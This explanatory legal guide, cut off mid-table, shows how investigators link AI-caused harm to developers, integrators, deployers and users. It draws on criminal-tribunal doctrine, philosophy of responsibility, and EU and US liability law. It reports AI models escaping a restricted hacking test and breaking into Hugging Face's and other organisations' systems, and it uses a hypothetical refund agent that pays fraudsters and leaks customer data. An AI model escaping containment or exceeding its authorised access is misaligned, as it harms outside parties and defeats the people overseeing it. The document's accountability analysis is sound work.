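# Linking AI-caused harm to the developers, deployers, users and systems responsible

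## What must be proved after harm is established

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system harms someone, or nearly does. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that draws mostly on news reports, uses roughly this definition. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes the database's editors' guide as covering any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. An event can meet this definition even when nobody knows who is responsible for it, and the people who trained the system, built a product on it and switched it on can each blame the others.

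International criminal tribunals have dealt with a similar difficulty since the 1990s, because they try presidents, ministers and generals for killings that other people carried out, often far away. Their investigators have learned to separate evidence that a crime happened from evidence that links the accused to it.

### Crime-base and linkage evidence

Suppose soldiers enter a village, meet no armed resistance and shoot some of the residents. Brown and Wiley (2020), in *International Criminal Investigative Collection Planning, Collection Management and Evidence Review*, give this as an example of a crime that investigators can establish fairly easily. Survivors can describe the shooting, and location data, photographs, weapons and bodies can supply the remaining details. All of this is crime-base evidence, which shows that a crime or harm took place, including what happened, where, when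 and to whom.

This evidence reveals little about the general at headquarters. To convict him, prosecutors need linkage evidence, which connects a proven crime or harm to a person or organisation that did not carry it out directly. In the village case, that means evidence of the chain of command between the general and the unit, the radio and e-mail traffic, his disciplinary powers, and any report of the killings that reached him. The categories overlap a little. For example, a survivor who remembers the gunmen's unit badge helps prove the shooting and also helps identify the unit, which is the first link to the general.

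Brown and Wiley, both veterans of the Yugoslavia tribunal, write that prosecutors almost always prove the crime base but often fail on linkage. Part of the reason is that the two need different witnesses. A villager who saw the shooting rarely knows anything about the general in charge. The people who do know served in his organisation, and the best documents are the ones it wrote for its own use. Investigators also have to understand how an army or a security service works day to day. Many came to the tribunals from ordinary police work, where they learned to interview victims and examine scenes, and they tend to keep collecting that kind of evidence. For a case against a senior figure, Brown and Wiley would devote only about a tenth of the effort to the crime base.

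That figure is a rule of thumb from experience. The two are severe critics of the International Criminal Court's prosecutors, though they allow for political obstruction and physical danger, and the failures they describe are real. In January 2019, the case against Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, and his co-accused Charles Blé Goudé collapsed after the men had spent roughly seven and five years in custody. The trial judges found too little evidence for the common plan, the inner circle and the shared intent that the prosecution had alleged in order to link the defendants to the crimes.

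In AI incidents too, the victim has the screenshot, bank statement or damaged server, while companies hold the test results, settings and internal messages. The crime base can also be hard to prove in AI cases. Brown and Wiley warn that civilian deaths in a battle between two armies do not by themselves prove a crime. Similarly, a patient who dies after hospital software misses her infection might have died even if the software had detected it.

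### The elements of superior responsibility

The tribunal doctrine closest to the AI problem is superior responsibility, also called command responsibility: a leader's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. Galand, Hunter and Utmelidze (2016), in *International Criminal Law Guidelines*, a handbook for practitioners, set out its requirements in detail. In short form they are:

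- **A crime by subordinates.** People under the accused committed a crime or were about to.
- **Effective control.** The accused had the material ability to prevent or punish it, whatever the formal title.
- **Knowledge or reason to know.** The accused knew, or had information that would put a superior on notice of the crimes and of the need to inquire.
- **Failure to prevent or punish.** The accused did not take the necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power.

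The phrase "knew or had reason to know" comes from the statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court words the knowledge requirement differently and also requires that the crimes result from the superior's failure to exercise proper control.

Superior responsibility is attractive for AI cases because it holds a superior liable for his own inaction, without proof that he gave an order. But the doctrine assumes a human subordinate who commits a crime, and an AI system is not a person in law. Investigators of AI harm can therefore use it to decide what to ask, but it does not supply a ready-made charge.

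### The chain of actors

Several parties may contribute to one harmful act. In a hypothetical case, an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. An employee tells the agent to clear the backlog overnight, and by morning it has paid a large sum to fraudsters and sent them other customers' addresses.

| Party | What it does | What it contributes to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the AI model and makes it available | The model's abilities and weaknesses, its safety training, the tests before release |
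| Integrator | Builds a product or agent on another organisation's model | The standing instructions, the tools within the agent's reach, payment limits, approval steps |
| Deployer (the shop) | Puts the system to use in its own activity | The decision to use it for refunds, access to money and customer data, supervision |
| User (the employee) | Gives the system its task | The request, and any detail or warning left out of it |
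| Agent | Pursues the task through a series of actions with tools, accounts or other software | The payments and the e-mails |
| Cloud host | Rents out the computers on which the system runs | Computing power, a network connection, the ability to cut both off |

One company may fill several of these roles, and a large developer that runs its own chatbot on its own machines fills most of them. Duties are also divided among people within each company, such as the engineer who set the payment limit and the manager who approved it with little scrutiny.

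### Five links

To get from the harm to any one of these parties, an investigation has to prove five things.

1. **Identity:** which system acted, and which people and organisations stood behind it. After an intrusion such as the one at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, nobody can settle the remaining links without this one.
2. **Cause:** that the system's actions, and the party's own contribution to them, produced the harm.
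3. **Control:** that the party could in practice have prevented, stopped or corrected what the system did.
4. **Knowledge:** that the party knew of the danger, or had information that should have made it inquire.
5. **Failure to act:** that the party left undone something reasonable that lay within its power.

Control, knowledge and failure to act carry over from superior responsibility with fairly small changes. Identity and cause need more work for an AI agent than for a soldier, who has a face and a unit, because an agent may run in many copies under other people's accounts. The standard of proof sets how sure the decision-maker must be of each link before making a finding. Some legal rules drop a link, most often knowledge.

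The links must be proved separately for each party. If the shop raised the payment limit without telling anyone, the developer may not have known about the change or been able to control it, but that does not weaken the case against the shop.

### Causal, legal and moral responsibility

"Responsible" has at least three meanings in these disputes, and people switch between them. Something is causally responsible if it helped cause the harm, as a worn brake cable can. The usual test, called but-for causation, is whether the harm would have happened without it. Legal responsibility means that the law imposes a consequence, such as a sentence, a fine or a duty to pay. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or owes an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds liability, accountability and the duties of a role to this list, and notes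 that in a technological society it can be hard to connect the person who acts directly to the person affected.

In the refund case, causal, legal and moral responsibility can fall on different parties. The agent caused the loss but is not answerable to anyone for it. The shop may owe its customers compensation even if no one there behaved badly. An engineer at the integrator who noticed the flaw and kept quiet may be morally to blame without being legally liable. A log showing that the agent sent the payments therefore establishes a causal link, but not who is legally liable or morally to blame.

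### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, listing many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues revisited all four barriers for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

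Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, objects to blaming only the organisation as a whole, because this makes its members either all equally guilty or all excused. He thinks investigators can trace responsibility to individuals much further than they usually try to, and his advice suits AI cases well.

Thompson first addresses the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If it excuses one person, it excuses each of the others too, and nobody is responsible. Thompson would still count an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Nobody in particular caused "the oil spill", but someone omitted the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. (Likewise, nobody in particular is responsible for "the AI going wrong", but someone probably is responsible for letting the agent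 pay strangers without approval.) Thompson does not require an executive to have foreseen the particular act, only that the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

Thompson admits that even after an inquiry has apportioned all the individual blame it can find, the total may look small compared with the disaster. His remedy is to appoint named overseers in advance to find and fix faults in how the organisation works, so that someone is responsible for the next failure. He contrasts this with the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which interviewed hundreds of people and wrote a 567-page report but deliberately assigned no individual blame. In tribunal terms, the commission gave an excellent account of events but did not establish linkage.

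### The responsibility gap

The "responsibility gap" is the suspicion that there may be no one to hold responsible for a harm, whereas the problem of many hands is that there are too many candidates. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, names Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow as the main philosophers who hold this view. Matthias argued in 2004 that the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for it because they can predict what it will do. They lose that ability when the machine keeps learning in use, and he thought this removed the grounds for holding them responsible.

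Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made the argument using a hypothetical war crime. An autonomous aircraft, fully aware of the situation, bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The programmers are hard to blame because they may have warned the buyer of this risk, and because a system that learns from experience will make choices they could not foresee, much as grown children surprise their parents. The case for blaming the commanding officer is stronger, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will go astray. But Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish the officer if the aircraft really does choose its own targets, because the officer did not control the choice. To punish the machine itself, we would have to believe that it could suffer, and he doubts that machines ever will. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are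 independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to answer for what they do.

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts philosophers into those who doubt that the responsibility gap exists, those who think it exists but don't worry much about it, and those who think it exists and do worry. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

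Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), denies that the gap exists and finds an "abundance" of responsible people. He begins with a blameless lorry driver who runs over a child. The driver still owes the parents an answer, because he caused the death and because everyone who drives has a duty to guard against accidents. Kiener holds that these two conditions are enough to make a person answerable, and that many people around an AI system meet both. In one of his examples, Carol's software speeds a car up whenever its sensors detect a clear road, and Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres with less grip. When the fog clears briefly, the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither contribution would have been enough alone, and both Carol and Dan must answer for the crash.

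Kiener and Sparrow partly address different questions. Sparrow looks for someone it would be fair to punish, while Kiener identifies people who owe an explanation, which he distinguishes from blame and legal liability. He concedes that having so many such people is a problem, since nobody can call them all to account and picking out a few seems arbitrary. His account therefore gives an investigator a good list of people to question, but control, knowledge and failure to act are still needed to distinguish between them.

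Superior responsibility also weakens Sparrow's case for excusing the officer. Human soldiers choose their own targets too, with more autonomy than the aircraft in his example, yet tribunals have convicted their commanders for failing to act. Some of the gap remains, because an officer with no warning and no means of stopping the weapon would escape liability under this doctrine, as he would if the killers were human. Whether a given AI case falls into that gap depends on evidence of what people knew and could do.

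### Who responds after harm

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) is the largest attempt to measure how often anyone responds to AI incidents in practice. It uses the whole AI Incident Database as downloaded on 10 March 2025, with 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka first sorted every incident by who was harmed and by whether the database named a developer and a deployer. The database counts anyone who produced part of the system as a developer, including integrators. They then read closely the 48 incidents in which editors had tagged at least one report as a response, 163 tagged reports in all. Finally, they compared similar incidents that did and did not draw a response.

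The database defines a response as a public official statement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. Only 5 of the 163 tagged reports met that definition. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and a report from a security-robot company whose machine had hit a toddler in a shopping centre. These statements contained promises of improvement but no detail about what would change. Most of the other tagged reports recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators, or quoted a company's reply to a journalist or regulator. In those replies, companies often shifted blame to others. For example, when a hospital algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said customers could adjust the model themselves.

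Knowing whom to ask did not seem to help:

| Who the database identifies | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation as both developer and deployer | 45% | 33% |
| Neither developer nor deployer | 9.4% | 29% |

Richards and colleagues conclude that an identifiable party does not make a response more likely, and may make it less likely. However, about 80% of the incidents with no identified party involve deepfakes, and their "responses" came from parents, police and lawmakers who were angry that there was nobody to pursue. The table therefore measures public reaction more than companies' acceptance of responsibility. The firmer result is that there were almost no official answers, even when the company's name was widely known.

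Comparisons between similar cases are suggestive but rest on very few incidents. Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay offended its users, but opened a formal investigation within a month when another organisation was harmed. The researchers found no response from the developer in cases where businesses had deployed a large technology company's language model. Companies gave more substantial answers when a regulator or court had power over them.

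Evidence for the crime base itself can be missing. In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reported that classmates had passed around AI-generated nude images of them. Some students and staff said they had seen the images in private group chats, but the police recovered none and so struggled to trace who had made them.

The database is a skewed sample because it relies on press reports, almost all in English, and a handful of submitters have supplied hundreds of reports each. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* treats even a database that overcounts as a probable lower bound on most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) accepts that uncertainty about causes and technical details is unavoidable in reports of this kind. News stories can often establish that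 something bad happened, but they seldom contain the evidence an investigator would need to link it to anyone.

Most incidents in the database have no public investigation reports, but Richards and colleagues mention an exception, the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Because it was a transport accident, public bodies investigated it and published their findings. The researcher Carl Macrae used their reports to identify twenty-four separate sources of risk, in the organisation as well as in the software.

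## Choosing the legal basis for holding each party responsible

An investigator chooses the legal basis early because it determines which of the five links need proof, and therefore which records to look for. In the refund case, customers who sue the shop for negligence need evidence of carelessness, most of which is in the shop's own files. A regulator who thinks the integrator advertised the agent dishonestly needs the advertisement and proof that it was untrue. A prosecutor has to show what a particular person intended or knew. Claimants usually plead several bases, often a different one against each party.

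The table gives the main bases in outline. Details differ between countries, and between American states.

| Legal basis | Usual target | What the claimant must show | Does the target's knowledge matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone whose carelessness contributed | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm that resulted from the failure | Partly: the danger must have been foreseeable |
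| Product liability | The manufacturer, so usually the integrator or developer | A defect, harm, and a causal link between them | Usually not, though American claims over design and warnings often turn on foreseeable risk |
| Liability for an agent or employee | The employer, or whoever appointed the agent | A wrong by the agent or employee in the course of the work | No |
| Consumer protection | The business that sold or ran the system | A misleading statement that matters to customers, or a practice that does them substantial and unavoidable injury | Usually not |
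| Criminal law | A person or a company | The prohibited act and the state of mind that the offence specifies | Usually yes |

Negligence applies to the widest range of defendants, but it is hard to prove from outside the company. The claimant has to show what a careful developer or deployer would have done, and the industry has few settled practices for comparison. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports a warning from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz that conduct that seems reasonable today may look negligent once standards are firmer. Investigators should therefore record what comparable companies were doing at the time of the incident, since a court may hear the case years later. The firm adds that contracts between a vendor and a deployer can divide the cost between them but do not bind consumers or regulators.

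One legal basis for holding deployers responsible is the rule that a company is liable for what its agents do. In *AI and Liability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that an AI agent is the agent of whoever deploys it, and that a company that would answer for a human writer or salesman should answer for the software that replaces them. The rule doesn't fit AI exactly, because an agent in the traditional sense is a person or company that can commit a wrong of its own, and software is neither. Courts have reached much the same result by treating the system's output as the company's own conduct. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for its chatbot as it would for its website.

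Agency law has been more useful for holding a vendor responsible. Workday sells software that screens job applicants, and an American court let discrimination claims against the company proceed on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers who used its tool. Because the agent in that theory is Workday and not its software, the court didn't have to decide what software can intend.

Consumer protection law is suited to cases in which many people each lose a little. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission could use its ban on unfair and deceptive practices against AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The commission does not have to prove intent. Consumers cannot sue under that ban themselves, so they depend on the commission to take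 the case unless state law gives them a similar claim.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers disagreed about whether that directive covered software. The new directive defines software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for that product.

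Liability is strict, so the claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Disclosure duties and presumptions help with this proof and are covered in the next step, securing the records. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release.

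Several parties can be liable:

- **The manufacturer of the finished product.** For an AI agent this is usually the integrator, or the developer if it sells the finished system under its own name.
- **The manufacturer of a defective component.** A developer falls here when an integrator builds a product on its model and the model is what was defective.
- **Anyone who substantially modifies the product** outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.
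- **The importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative**, if the manufacturer is outside the Union. Failing both, a warehousing and delivery firm can be liable.
- **A distributor**, or in some circumstances an online marketplace, that fails to name one of these parties within a month of being asked.

The list does not include ordinary deployers, so the shop in the refund case would be liable under the directive only if it had substantially changed the agent. Raising a payment limit alone might not count as a substantial change.

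The directive is narrower in the harms it covers than in the defendants it reaches. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data that the owner uses only for professional purposes. So the shop could not use the directive to recover its lost money, its customers could not use it to claim for the exposure of their addresses, and a company whose servers an agent had broken into would need another legal basis.

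Knowledge matters again in one defence, under which a manufacturer escapes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. Member states may restrict the defence, which is one reason to read the national statute as well as the directive.

The other reason is that a directive takes effect through national law. Each member state had until 9 December 2026 to write this one into its own statutes, and an injured person sues under those statutes. If a state is late, the person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Release dates also need checking, because a service launched in 2025 may still come under the new rules if a later update changed it substantially. Under the directive's preamble, the product counts as newly placed on the market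 when the change is made.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. A European who claims for discrimination or lost income, without any injury or property damage, therefore still depends mainly on national law, which differs between member states.

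### The excuse that the AI acted alone

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the law applies in civil cases and does not affect federal criminal law.

AB 316 does not create a claim. The claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or whatever else the chosen basis requires, and the defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or blame someone else. In the refund case, the integrator could not argue that the agent decided by itself, but it could argue that the shop raised the limit without telling it, which might be a good defence. The rule's future is uncertain because Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill that would set a federal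 duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court issued an interim injunction and held Google directly liable for statements in one of its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. The overview wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams and operating under shifting names, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026).

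Until then, Google could rely on the protection German law gives to those who merely host or link to other people's words, who are generally liable only once they know of the problem. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons for refusing that protection: the summaries use their own wording, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and the judges thought that treating them as search results would leave victims with no remedy. The court also rejected the defence that users could check the summaries for themselves. Claimants therefore need much less evidence, because a company that speaks in its own name does not need to be told that a statement is false before it is liable.

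The ruling is a limited precedent. It comes from a regional court, and under German law a court can order a company to stop publishing without proof of fault, while damages usually require it. Google said it would appeal, and Security Management quoted its spokesperson as saying the decision was not yet final. Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews if it stands. He calculates 16,000 false summaries a second from an error rate of about 10%, but he assumes that every Google search produces an overview, so the true number is probably lower.

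### Intent in American hacking law

Criminal law has had the most trouble with autonomous agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced, in an environment connected to the internet only through one piece of intermediary software. The models found a flaw in that software, got out, and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that its models had entered three organisations' systems. No employee of either company had told the models to attack these victims.

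The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not bring charges under the present statute over these agentic AI hacks. Charging the company does not avoid the difficulty because, as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains, a corporation's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, and AI has no intent in the conventional legal sense.

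Some lawyers think recklessness could offer a way round this. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point to a clause that covers anyone who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. They argue that it might cover a company that switches off safeguards and leaves a capable model some connection to the outside world. But recklessness in that clause applies only to the damage, so the prosecution would still lack the intentional access it needs.

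The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same weakness. Robert Morris released a self-copying program in 1988 that crippled many computers. An appeal court upheld his conviction although he had not meant to do such damage, but he had written the program to enter other people's machines. In a civil case they also cite, Porsche deliberately sent cars a software update that caused unintended damage. OpenAI, by contrast, did not mean to send anything to Hugging Face.

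A better route for prosecutors is to prove knowledge through earlier warnings. Courts accept wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of facts that would confirm a crime, as a substitute for knowledge. Alston & Bird sort cases by how the user instructed the agent. A user who orders a break-in is guilty in the ordinary way. If the instructions were vague, the case depends on whether a break-in was foreseeable and whether the user avoided finding out. If the agent did something nobody anticipated, intent is very hard to prove unless someone had ignored warnings or switched off safety controls. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say that it did not know. This is slightly overstated, because a company can know that models sometimes break out without knowing that a particular test would let one out. But the argument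 gets stronger with every incident, so an investigator should establish when each company learned of the previous ones.

Liability can also depend on who "accessed" the computer. Perplexity sells a browser whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its users, and Amazon sued to stop it. A district court issued an order in Amazon's favour in March 2026, but a federal appeal court lifted it on 4 August, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that when a user gives the agent a task on Amazon's site, it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers. The judges noted limits to this holding and decided only whether Amazon was likely to win. If other courts follow them, liability for access will tend to move from developers to users.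 That might not help OpenAI over Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself had given its models the task.

Officials have set different priorities for enforcement. An executive order of June 2026 told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in September, however, the FBI director suggested his agents would concentrate on those who build models with criminal intent. None of the American companies whose models escaped from tests fits that description.

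### The bills in Congress and the case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable under current law. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him and covers two proposals that would narrow this gap in different ways.

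On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking statute. 葉 (2026) gives the fullest account of its terms, in Chinese, in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would face criminal and civil liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face both if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill, but a day later LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* of plans to introduce it.

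On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act for comment before introducing a formal bill. The draft would make developers liable for harm their AI agents cause, even if the developers took reasonable care. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would make it easier for third parties to sue.

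An older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would give people harmed by AI a federal product liability claim on four grounds: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect (Drug & Device Law, 2025). Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) adds that a deployer could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent. For now, claimants depend on state law and on rulings such as Garcia v. Character.AI, in which a court allowed a product liability claim over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot's developer.

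Investigators would need different evidence under each of these drafts. Under Hawley and Murphy's bill, the case against a developer would depend on test results, warnings and decisions about safeguards. Trahan's draft would make most of that evidence unnecessary, leaving the parties to dispute which system acted and what it caused.

That saving is a large part of the argument for strict liability. An outsider can rarely tell whether a laboratory took reasonable care, and a court may lack any standard to judge it by. A developer that must pay for every harm also has a reason to delay a risky release or take precautions that no court would have thought to require. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who opposes new regulation, has told Congress that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety, though he did not say whether they should pay when they had been careful.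 Some supporters want strict liability only for the gravest harms. Ohm proposed it for serious injury or death connected with an AI cyber incident. Arnold (2023), in a statement to senators, supported it for attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from weapons of mass destruction.

One objection to strict liability is that it would hold developers liable for harm they may have had no practical way to prevent, such as when a criminal misuses a model or an integrator strips out its safeguards. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be liable for misuse by third parties and Congress would avoid open-ended rules that could produce excessive lawsuits. Strict liability might also reduce competition, because large companies can insure themselves or absorb a judgment more easily than small ones. Several Republicans at the September hearing worried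 mainly about falling behind China.

The objection about control is strong when several companies stand between the developer and the harm, but weak when the developer ran the agent itself. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose the test, the safeguards and the network connection, and Hugging Face had agreed to none of it. A strict liability rule for harm to outsiders from a developer's own testing would be much easier to defend than one covering everything anyone does with a model. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2 December 2026) still found essential gaps in liability, especially for developers.

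### Whether superior responsibility can carry over to AI

Hawley and Murphy's test for developers, which combines knowledge or constructive knowledge with a failure to take reasonable measures, closely resembles superior responsibility. It is tempting to apply the tribunal doctrine directly, with the agent as the subordinate and the chief executive as the general. The argument against doing so has four steps:

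1. A superior answers only for a crime that a subordinate committed or was about to commit.
2. Such a crime requires a guilty mind.
3. An AI agent has no guilty mind in law.
4. The agent therefore commits no crime, and the superior has nothing to answer for.

The first step rests on solid authority. Naser Orić commanded Bosnian Muslim forces in Srebrenica, where captors beat Serb detainees, some of them to death, in 1992 and 1993. Trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted him in 2006 of failing to prevent murder and cruel treatment. The appeal judges did not doubt that grave crimes had taken place, but they acquitted him in July 2008. The trial judges had identified only one culpable subordinate, a military police commander named Atif Krdžić, and had never determined whether he was himself criminally responsible or whether Orić knew or had reason to know of his conduct. An investigator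 who could prove every action of an AI agent would still lack a finding that a subordinate was criminally responsible, as the trial judges did in Orić's case.

The second step holds for war crimes and for hacking as Congress has defined it, but not for every offence. National laws on food, pollution and workplace safety often punish violations regardless of intent.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. One response is to treat the agent as if it were human. Ohm did this at the Senate hearing when he suggested taking the published reports on the OpenAI incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, would read like an indictment with a confession in it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the "Fictive Approach" and objects that agents can do things that would be very hard for a human to do, so judges and jurors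 may struggle to imagine a human doing them. The Hugging Face intrusion, with about 17,000 actions in under two days, is already close to such a case. The essay's preferred approach is to give AI agents legal duties of their own, which would supply the missing lawbreaker. Either approach would need legislation before anyone could go to prison under it, since criminal courts may not create an offence after the event.

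The fourth step fails if there is a guilty human between the executive and the agent. Suppose an engineer deliberately uses an agent to attack a competitor's servers, and her director finds out and does nothing. The engineer is a subordinate who has committed a crime, so the structure of superior responsibility fits. But that doctrine belongs to the law of war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. Ordinary criminal law has no general equivalent, and the director's failure to act might not be an offence.

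Writers on autonomous weapons have already debated most of these questions. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic concluded in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that command responsibility would ordinarily fail for a fully autonomous weapon, because a robot cannot form criminal intent and a commander may be unable to foresee its acts or punish it. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof accepted in *War Torts* (2016) that there might be no guilty individual, and proposed that the state using the weapon pay compensation. Schulzke was more hopeful about dividing responsibility along the chain of command. The disagreement is mostly about commanders who had no warning. If an officer deploys a weapon knowing that it will probably kill civilians unlawfully, prosecutors can charge the officer directly for that decision, without having to treat the weapon as a subordinate.

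Superior responsibility can still guide the collection of evidence, but the charge has to come from another law. The closest match for individual executives is the American "responsible corporate officer" doctrine. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a large supermarket chain, when inspectors found rats in its warehouses. He had been warned and had left the problem to subordinates. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction under federal food law. The prosecution had to show only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so, not that he had intended it or taken part in it. An officer who was powerless to prevent or correct the violation has a defence.

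This doctrine requires control and a failure to act, but not knowledge. It also does not require a subordinate with a guilty mind, so an AI system's lack of one would not matter. However, the doctrine developed around public health and welfare statutes that punish violations without proof of intent, and the hacking statute is not one of them. Murphy has said that executives whose products cause damage could face prison, but Congress would have to create the offence before prosecutors could convict an executive who lacked intent.

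## Securing the records, including those the company holds

Proof depends on records whichever legal basis an investigator chooses, and many records don't last long. Companies delete logs to save storage and protect privacy, developers retire old models, and insurers scrap wrecked cars. The first job after an incident is therefore to stop routine deletion. Lawyers usually begin with a preservation letter, which asks the company to keep everything connected with named systems, accounts and dates.

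A court can order a company to keep records that it would normally erase. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to those users. Its duty to keep storing new conversations ended that September. Physical evidence needs to be preserved too. Mike Nelson, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), advises Tesla owners to tell their insurer after a serious accident that they want the car "put on hold" until they know what happened.

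### What to preserve

The table lists the main records of an AI incident. The times are rough, because they depend on contracts and settings.

| Record | Usual holder | How it can vanish | What it can help prove | What it cannot prove alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and system instructions | User, integrator, developer | Some vendors delete them after about 30 days; updates overwrite old instructions | What the user asked for and which standing rules applied | That the agent followed the rules |
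| Trace: the recorded inputs, outputs, tool calls and results of one run | Integrator or deployer, sometimes the developer | Within days, if nobody has switched on longer storage | What the agent did, and in what order | Why it did so, even if the trace includes the model's written reasoning |
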